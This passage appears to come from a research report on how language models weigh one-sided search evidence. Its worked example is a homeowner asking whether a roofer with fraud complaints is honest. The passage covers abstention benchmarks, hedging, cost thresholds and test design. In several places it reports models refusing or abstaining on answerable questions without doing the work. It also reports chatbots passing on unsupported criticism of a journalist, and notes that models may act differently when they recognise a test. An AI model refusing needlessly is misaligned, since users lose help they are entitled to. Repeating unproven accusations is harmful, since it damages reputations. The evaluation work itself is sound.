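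The models still answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly when the documents were insufficient, so abstaining from all such questions would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues combined the judge's label with the model's own confidence to predict errors, and let the developer choose how high the predicted risk must be before the model abstains. Among the questions the models answered, this method raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 per cent.

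In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions that a careful person wouldn't answer outright, such as what dose to give a dog of unknown weight. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24 per cent less often, on average, than the versions without that training, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A prompt describing when not to answer helped considerably.

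Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do much better when the task offers abstention as an answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models about changes in satellite images and let them reply "insufficient evidence". Ten models gave that reply in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was correct, but Gemini 3 Flash gave it in only 5. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to choose the right legal ruling from a list or abstain. When every ruling on the list was wrong, it still chose one 60 per cent of the time, and its confidence in those choices averaged 91 per cent.

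The models tested on CROWN-QA did better when a document was explicitly marked as incomplete, but a less obvious sign may not be enough. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) tested a system on 1,000 medical notes missing their timing clues. In 579 cases, the system received a notice with an otherwise intact note and always abstained. In the other 421, the note's text contained a placeholder, and the system abstained only 21 per cent of the time. Search results about a roofer have neither a notice nor a placeholder to show that information is missing.

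Some of the newest models instead decline too often. In *EarthRecord*, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra declined 30 to 43 per cent of the questions that asked them to recognise something in the images, although "insufficient evidence" was never the right answer to these. They usually gave up after two or three steps, mostly without opening an image. For each of the three, Claude Opus 5.5 reliably answered between a third and just over half of the questions that model always declined. The three models' caution did have a benefit on questions that needed a map. When they answered these, they were right 85 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 78 per cent for two models that seldom declined.

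Searching for more evidence can reduce needless abstention. In *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), agents had to decide whether the evidence permitted an action. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrongly declined to act in 55 per cent of the safe cases when it couldn't obtain the missing evidence, and in 31 per cent when it could. A model asked about the roofer should therefore check the licence register before it says it can't tell. Training a model to abstain only when it should is harder. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) cites work showing that scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing, and other work in which rewards for abstaining led a model to refuse too much.

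### Ways to express doubt

Words such as "may", "possibly" and "appears" are too vague to help much, although adding one is the easiest way to express doubt. "This firm may be fraudulent" is true of any roofer, whether the probability of fraud is 2 per cent or 60, and a homeowner who reads it will probably remember "fraudulent" better than "may".

Attribution is more informative if it is specific. When Perplexity wrote that the invented Fred Brazeal "is reported as" having done various things, it left out who had reported them and how the writer knew. If the homeowner reads "Two posts on a complaints site say the firm kept a deposit", she knows what kind of source she is relying on, though she still doesn't know how much to believe it.

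A probability can state uncertainty precisely, at least in principle. But the earlier figure of 17 per cent for a roofer with one fraud complaint looks more exact than it is, since other defensible base rates gave 9 and 29 per cent. A single number also shows only the balance of the evidence, not how much evidence there is, so a model that gives one should add a range and explain which assumption matters most. If the model has no good basis for a base rate, it may honestly be able to say only that this roofer is more likely to be a fraud than a typical roofer, but probably isn't one.

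Stating what the model searched conveys some of the weight of the evidence. The homeowner can judge "I searched for the firm's name and found three pages" differently from "I checked the county's court records for the past ten years". The developer can also check the statement against the search log, which isn't possible with a word like "may". But many readers won't know what to infer from the statement. Someone who doesn't know how rarely small firms get reviews may still find it suspicious that the search found no praise.

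Finally, the model can decline to give a verdict. This is the right answer to "Is this firm a fraud?" if the pages can't settle the question, but if the model also leaves out the complaints, it deprives the homeowner of a possible warning. The answer can also sound like an accusation, as in "I was unable to verify that this firm is legitimate," even though the model would have to write the same about most honest roofers.

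These methods work best together. A poor answer to the homeowner might be:

> This company appears to be a scam. Customers report that it takes deposits and never completes the work. You should avoid it.

The word "appears" hardly softens this, and "customers report" could mean two people or two hundred. A better answer from the same three pages would be:

> I can't tell from what I found whether this firm is honest. A search for its name returned a directory entry and two complaints that it took a deposit and never did the work. I don't know whether the complaints come from different customers or whether the firm disputes them. Small roofers get few reviews, so the lack of praise means little. I haven't checked court records or the licence register. Before paying anything, I'd look up the firm's licence, ask for proof of insurance and speak to some recent customers. I'd also avoid paying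 a large deposit.

The better answer states the accusation in full, and someone who reads only its first and last sentences still learns that the question is unresolved and how to protect herself. It is longer, so a homeowner in a hurry may prefer the short answer. It gives no probability because the model in this example has no measured rate of fraud to start from.

### What each mistake costs

A cautious answer can do harm if the roofer is a fraud. Of the 708 firms with a complaint in the earlier example, 120 were fraudulent. Suppose 708 homeowners each ask about a different one of these firms, and each would lose a £5,000 deposit to a fraudulent roofer. If the model doesn't mention unproven complaints, 120 homeowners would lose a total of £600,000. The complaint may also be the only warning, since half of the fraudulent roofers in the example never appear in the regulator's register.

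How sure a model should be before it warns someone depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the probability of fraud, $M$ the loss if the firm is fraudulent and the model gives no warning, and $F$ the loss if the firm is honest and the model warns against it. If a warning always prevents the fraud, it does more good than harm when $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, or in other words when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

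The table sets $M$ at £5,000 and uses rough guesses for $F$.

| Warning | Loss if the firm is honest | Probability of fraud needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Check its insurance and keep the deposit small" | £50 | 1% |
| "Hire somebody else" | £2,000 | 29% |
| "This firm is a fraud" | £50,000 | 91% |

Simple precautions are worth taking if the probability of fraud is at least 1 per cent. The base rate is 2 per cent, so a model could recommend them for every small roofer without accusing anyone. For the 708 homeowners, the precautions would cost about £35,000 in total and would save £300,000 even if they stopped only half of the frauds.

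The threshold for advising "Hire somebody else" is 29 per cent. One complaint, at 17 per cent, doesn't reach it, but complaints from two separate customers, at 34 per cent, would. The advice may therefore depend on whether two pages describe the same lost deposit, which the model could try to find out.

These thresholds depend on whose losses count. If the homeowner considers only herself, she has good reason to switch from a roofer with a 17 per cent risk to an average one with a 2 per cent risk, since this saves her £750 on average for perhaps an hour of phone calls. An economist might add that society as a whole loses nothing if the firm is honest, because another roofer earns the £2,000 instead. The result is still unfair to the honest firm, which could lose job after job if the model gives other homeowners the same answer.

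The 91 per cent threshold applies to a public statement that could ruin an honest business. If true, such a statement might also protect more than one homeowner. If it saved five deposits, the threshold would fall to 67 per cent, still far above what two complaints could justify under these assumptions.

### Reporting an accusation without endorsing it

The model can report that two pages accuse the roofer of keeping a deposit without being 91 per cent sure of fraud, as long as the pages do make that accusation and are about this firm. The homeowner can then judge the firm using the report and what she knows herself, such as how it treated her neighbour, but if the model writes "this firm is a fraud", it makes that judgment for her.

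The distinction also matters when somebody copies the answer. If a website quotes "two posts on a complaints site allege", readers can still see where the claim came from. If it quotes "this firm is a fraud", the next search may return that page as an apparent third source against the roofer, even though there are still only two complaints.

*AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) describes a similar case involving Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote in 2023 about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Other companies' chatbots later began to criticise him when people asked about him, probably because their training text included discussions of that article. The answers often began with accurate facts about his career, then added unsupported criticism, for example that he was sensationalist. Krueger and Osler call this gossip, meaning a negative judgment about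 someone absent, passed on without proof. They argue that the accurate details and friendly tone make it easier to believe, and that people can lose their reputation or their work because of it.

An accurate report can still mislead if the model unfairly leaves something out. "Two customers accuse the firm of fraud" is accurate even if the model omitted a third page that describes a good job. Repeating an accusation also spreads it, and some readers will believe it however carefully the model attributes it. That may be reason enough to leave out a trivial or malicious rumour about a private person. Two detailed complaints about lost deposits are different, because they bear directly on whether the homeowner should pay this firm in advance.

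## How to test whether a model allows for one-sided evidence

Suppose a model reads the homeowner's three pages and advises her to find another roofer. A tester can't tell from the advice alone whether the model considered who writes complaints and how few small firms get reviews, or just repeated the accusation. To find out, the tester can change one feature of the evidence at a time and check whether the answer changes by the right amount.

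### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest experiment is to compare a model's answers with search on and off. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 health questions, and a search agent's yes-or-no answer changed for 46 of them. But switching search on changes the number of pages, their slant and their sources together, so the comparison can't show which of these affected the answers.

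A more precise test keeps the wording of the question ("Is this firm trustworthy?") and the two complaint pages fixed. The model gives a probability of fraud as well as a verdict, because a count of verdicts, such as Yang and colleagues' stance score, misses changes in the model's stated probability that leave the verdict the same.

The tester also needs reference points. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) recommends running the same questions with no evidence, with all the available evidence, with what a search retrieved, and with only the relevant passages. For the roofer, the run without pages gives the model's starting estimate. If the model puts the probability of fraud at 15 per cent both with and without the complaints, they had no effect on its estimate, even if 15 per cent is a reasonable figure.

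The tester then varies five features. One is the number of favourable pages, which could be none, one or two. Each favourable page should replace a neutral page of the same length, so that a longer input can't explain a change in the answer.

A test can also vary what the prompt says about the search's coverage. The prompt could mention a review site that contacts every customer, then say that the search could open all of the site's pages, say that it could open only a tenth of them, or leave the share out. The pages stay the same, as in CROWN-QA's matched pairs, so only the stated coverage can affect the answer. The version that leaves it out matters because search tools rarely report their coverage. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were much better at noticing missing text when a placeholder marked the gap, so a model might pass when the prompt states the coverage and fail when it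 doesn't.

The prompt can also show the search query, either the firm's name alone or the name plus "scam", while the tester keeps the pages the same. A model that allows for selection should rate the firm as less suspicious when the query includes "scam", because such a search finds complaints about many honest firms too. A model that treats the word as a hint of wrongdoing will rate the firm as more suspicious.

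The question format should stay fixed, because *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that the effect of one-sided arguments depended on whether models had to answer a yes-or-no question or agree or disagree with a statement. Language may matter too, and *The Language Blind Spot* (2026) tests this by asking about the same brands in twelve European languages.

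One way to test for double counting is to add a note saying whether the two complaints come from one customer or two. The layout has to stay the same, because it can affect the model's answer on its own. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, four small models gave the answer supported by the text a probability 10 to 33 percentage points higher when the same 160 words were presented as four records instead of one. The effect was in the same direction in a further experiment that also fixed the number of records and the total length.

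Finally, the firm can be invented, obscure or well known. Comparing obscure firms with well-known ones shows the effect of prior knowledge. If the model has no prior knowledge of either an obscure firm or an invented one but treats them differently, it may have recognised the invented firm as part of a test. To separate obscure firms from well-known ones, the tester could use NameRank, a measure from *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026). NameRank counts a name as recognised only if the model's answer includes a true, specific fact that could not be guessed from the question.

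The test varies the number of favourable pages (three options), the description of coverage (three), the query (two), the note about the customers (two) and the kind of firm (three), which gives 108 combinations. Using twenty firms of each kind would require 2,160 answers per model. Running every combination (a factorial design) shows whether one feature changes the effect of another, for example whether coverage has less effect on answers about firms already familiar to the model.

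A model may notice something about its evidence without using it in its judgment. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had been right more often. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5 per cent of the time, but swapping the two track records had no net effect on which report it chose. GPT-6 Sol always identified the more reliable source and always changed its choice to match when the track records were swapped. Zhang and colleagues asked the two questions in separate conversations so that asking about reliability could not prompt the model to consider it when choosing a report. A tester could similarly ask in one conversation how much of the review site the search covered, and in another whether the roofer is honest.

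### Working out the right answer

A tester usually can't find out which real roofers are dishonest, but she can simulate firms and choose which are fraudulent. Suppose a program creates 1,000 firms, 20 of them fraudulent. With the complaint rates assumed earlier, the search finds a complaint about 12 of the fraudulent firms and about 59 of the honest ones. A model that calls every firm with a complaint fraudulent is therefore right in about 17 per cent of those cases.

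The test also includes a review site, which we assume has praise for 95 per cent of honest firms and 40 per cent of fraudulent ones, whether or not anyone has complained about them. In the starting version, both complaint pages come from one customer, the query is the firm's name, and the search can open only a random tenth of the review site's pages and finds no praise. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these features.

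| Version of the test | Correct probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| Starting version | 18% |
| The search finds praise | 8% |
| The search could open every page of the review site and finds no praise | 71% |
| The query included "scam" | 4% |
| The complaints come from two customers, independently | 68% |

The same two pages can thus justify anything from a mild concern to a strong suspicion.

These answers are correct only if the prompt gives the model the rates, as it did in Shao and colleagues' test of dependent reports. Including the rates tests whether the model can do the calculation, but it also tells the model what to consider. A second version should leave out the rates, and a third should only remind the model that it may not have seen everything, as Enke's on-screen reminder did for people. If a model answers correctly with the rates, badly without them, and better after the reminder,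 its main problem is that it doesn't account for missing evidence unless prompted.

Without the rates, more than one base rate is defensible, so no single number is correct. The tester can still check whether the model's answers fall within a reasonable range and move in the right direction when the evidence changes.

The simulation can't show whether a model knows how common fraud really is among roofers, because the tester chose the rates.

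### Measuring the response

The most basic measure is the shift, which is how much the model's probability changes between two versions that differ in one feature. Adding praise to the starting version should lower the probability by about 10 percentage points. A model that goes from 60 to 30 per cent has moved in the right direction but about three times as far as it should, and both of its answers are much too high.

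To measure asymmetry, the tester compares the response to a negative set of pages with the response to a mirrored positive set. Let $q_0$ be the model's probability of fraud with no pages, $q_-$ its probability after the complaints, and $q_+$ its probability after equally informative praise. The asymmetry is

$$A = \left|\operatorname{logit} q_- - \operatorname{logit} q_0\right| - \left|\operatorname{logit} q_+ - \operatorname{logit} q_0\right|$$

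where $\operatorname{logit} q$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A positive value means that the model reacts more strongly to the complaints. Percentage points would be misleading here. From a base rate of 2 per cent, a complaint that multiplies the odds of fraud by 10 raises the probability by 15 points, while praise that divides the odds by 10 lowers it by less than 2. A perfect reasoner would look biased against the firm on that scale, but has an asymmetry of zero on the logarithmic one. An answer of exactly 0 or 100 per cent has no finite logarithm, so the tester has to adjust it slightly, for example by treating 0 as 0.1 per cent.

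Written answers need a different measure. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) breaks an answer about a political topic into single facts and calculates the share of each side's slanted facts that the answer repeats. By this measure, a model that repeated 80 per cent of the details in the complaints but 30 per cent of those in the praise would show a slant, even if its verdict was neutral.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probabilities. It is the average of $(q-Y)^2$, where $q$ is the model's probability of fraud and $Y$ is 1 if the firm is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest, so lower scores are better. Shao and colleagues point out that the expected score has two parts:

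$$E\left[(q-Y)^2\right] = b(1-b) + (q-b)^2$$

Here $b$ is the correct probability given what the prompt discloses. The first part is uncertainty that no model could remove, and the second is the squared distance between the model's answer and $b$. The table shows how four fixed answers would score on the 71 firms with a complaint, before anyone checks the review site.

| Probability of fraud given for every firm | Correct verdicts | Brier score | Squared distance from the correct 17% |
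|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 50% | No verdict | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0% | 83% | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 17% | 83% | 0.14 | 0 |

A model that ignores every complaint gets as many verdicts right as one that gives the correct probability, and its Brier score is only slightly worse. So the test also needs versions where fraud is likely. In the version where the search could open the whole review site and found no praise, always answering 0 per cent would give a Brier score of about 0.71.

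The tester can also use the Brier score on real firms if she knows which were fraudulent, even if she can't calculate $b$. When she compares two prompts on the same firms, the unavoidable part of the score is the same for both, so the prompt with the lower score probably brings the model closer to the correct probabilities.

The homeowner and the roofer may care more about two kinds of mistake. One is wrongful accusation, where the model calls an honest firm fraudulent. A model that accuses every firm with a complaint wrongly accuses only 6 per cent of honest firms (59 of 980), but 83 per cent of its accusations are wrong (59 of 71). The tester should report both figures, because the first alone suggests that wrongful accusations are rare.

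The other mistake is needless abstention, where the model gives no verdict even though the evidence supports one. To measure it, the test must include firms with decisive records, such as a fraud conviction that names the owner and the address. A model that always answers "I can't tell" would never accuse anyone wrongly, but it would fail on all of these firms.

### What faithfulness scores miss

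Developers often score an answer for faithfulness, the share of its factual claims that the retrieved pages support. An answer that repeats one-sided evidence can score well, and allowing for the one-sidedness can lower the score. For example, "Small roofers get few reviews" helps the homeowner interpret the missing praise, but none of the pages retrieved for her contains it. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, used a typical rule that counts a claim as unsupported if no source states it, even if it is true. Under this rule, an answer with four claims from the pages plus the sentence about small roofers would score 80 per cent, and an answer that only repeated the complaints would score 100.

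EJAI, a system that helps residents examine evidence about proposed data centres, includes an AI "Corporate Executive" that argues for building them. The sources supported 91 per cent of this persona's factual claims, but it left out some of the evidence that conflicted with its priorities. A second score, for coverage, revealed the omissions by showing that the persona covered 85 per cent of the points the questions required. This worked because the missing evidence was among the retrieved material. The roofer's satisfied customers never appear in the homeowner's results, so a coverage score like this one could not reveal that they are missing.

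A claim can also match its source but be about the wrong firm. In *Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026), two people checked company facts against the web pages that AI systems cited for them. The checkers accepted 97 per cent of one system's claims, but only 50 per cent were acceptable under the study's written rule that a claim must be about the company in the question.

### Tests that cover part of the problem

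The developers of Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss research institutions, tested it for defamation of private people before release. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two manual checks in five languages. In one, testers asked about a lawsuit that never existed, to see whether the model would treat it as real. In the other, they asked for biographies and looked for any that were accurate enough to identify a real person but wrong about that person's life. The model almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian, which the team included as a language with little training text. It refused most requests for biographies.

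The report gives no figures for these checks. The model also had no retrieved pages to read, so the checks show how it handles a false premise, not how it weighs two genuine complaints. Refusals are also hard to interpret without measuring how often the model refuses needlessly. In a separate test made up largely of harmless questions that sound risky, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6 to 81.5 per cent over the later stages of training, and the larger model's from 2.9 to 67.6 per cent. Some of those questions deserved a refusal, but a model that refuses this readily would probably pass many defamation tests without judging any evidence.

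Pačes-Wiles and colleagues tested whether EJAI's answers disclose missing evidence. They withheld local testimony, documents or statistics needed to answer each question. An AI judge then labelled each answer "acknowledged" if it stated the gap, "overclaimed" if it made a confident claim anyway, or "not addressed" if it did neither. The answer acknowledged the gap in 32 of 33 cases. In the other case, EJAI defined "carbon-free energy" from general knowledge.

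This result is partly due to the system's instructions, which require a sentence naming whatever is missing. The labels also don't show whether the gap affected the conclusion, since a model could write "this firm is a fraud, although I found no reply from the owner" and count as having acknowledged the gap. A tester could still use the labels for the roofer by withholding his customers' praise, but she would also need to check the model's probability of fraud and run a version with nothing withheld, where a warning about missing evidence would be a mistake.

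No published benchmark seems to combine obscure entities, mostly negative evidence and known coverage. CROWN-QA has known coverage but no accusations. AfriBizClaims, by Gibba and colleagues, comes closest on obscurity. Its 150 questions concern companies in six African countries, and 66 of them name a company. Of these companies, 42 are real and 24 are fictitious. A label records whether a public page supplies each fact that a question asks for, such as a company's website or head-office city.

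Two simple search systems gave no facts about any of the fictitious companies. A more complicated agent gave facts about other companies in response to 5 of the 24 fictitious names. It abstained on the other 19 without starting any research, so those abstentions are not evidence of caution. A tester who counts abstentions should therefore check the search log.

AfriBizClaims has no questions about honesty and no deliberately one-sided sets of pages. Its "unanswerable" label for a real company means that nobody found a page with the fact, so the company's true coverage is unknown. A tester could extend AfriBizClaims by writing complaints about its fictitious companies and stating how a search had found them.

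### Threats to validity

Invented firms let the tester control all the evidence, but an odd name and exactly two web pages may lead a model to respond as if it were being tested, either more carefully than usual or as if solving a puzzle. Comparing its answers about invented firms with its answers about obscure real ones helps detect this. An invented name can also belong to a real person or firm, so the tester should search for each name before using it. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026), on checking bank customers for bad press, notes that a common name may match thousands of people.

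The test needs believable complaints. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, the most dangerous error is one the model already finds plausible, and tests that insert arbitrary errors can miss it. But using only pages that mislead the model would exaggerate the problem. Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if a baseline agent gave the unsafe answer with the planted page but not without it. Their highest reported failure rate, 90.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini, therefore does not estimate how often ordinary search results mislead a model.

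AI judges make mistakes too. When Pačes-Wiles and colleagues had AI judges check the same sample of claims, GPT-4o flagged 4 per cent as unsupported and GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 per cent, while 9 per cent of the labels given by people were "unsupported". People can also be poor judges. In a human check by Gibba and colleagues, the checkers marked a claim as supported even though the web page it cited was dead. Two AI judges agreed almost perfectly on the same claims, but they may make the same mistakes. Asking the model for a numerical probability removes the need for a judge on the main measures, but written answers still need one.

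Tests with real names can harm people. If a tester publishes false accusations to see whether models repeat them, customers and other search engines may find the accusations too. Reboot Online invented a person, Fred Brazeal, to avoid accusing a real one, but it still put its false profiles on public websites. Dong and colleagues instead inserted an AI-written page into genuine search results inside a closed test system, so nobody else saw it. A tester studying real firms could use only accusations that a court has already decided, and keep the models' answers private.

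Live search makes results hard to repeat. Gibba and colleagues ran their systems twice on the same day with the same questions. The lists of companies from the two runs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.95 for a system using a fixed collection of pages, 0.80 for one using live web search, and 0.36 for the agent. If a favourable page about the roofer appeared in one run but not the next, the tester could mistake the page's effect for the effect of a new prompt. Saving the pages and giving every model the same copies prevents this. A separate test with live search would then show how often real queries return one-sided sets of pages.
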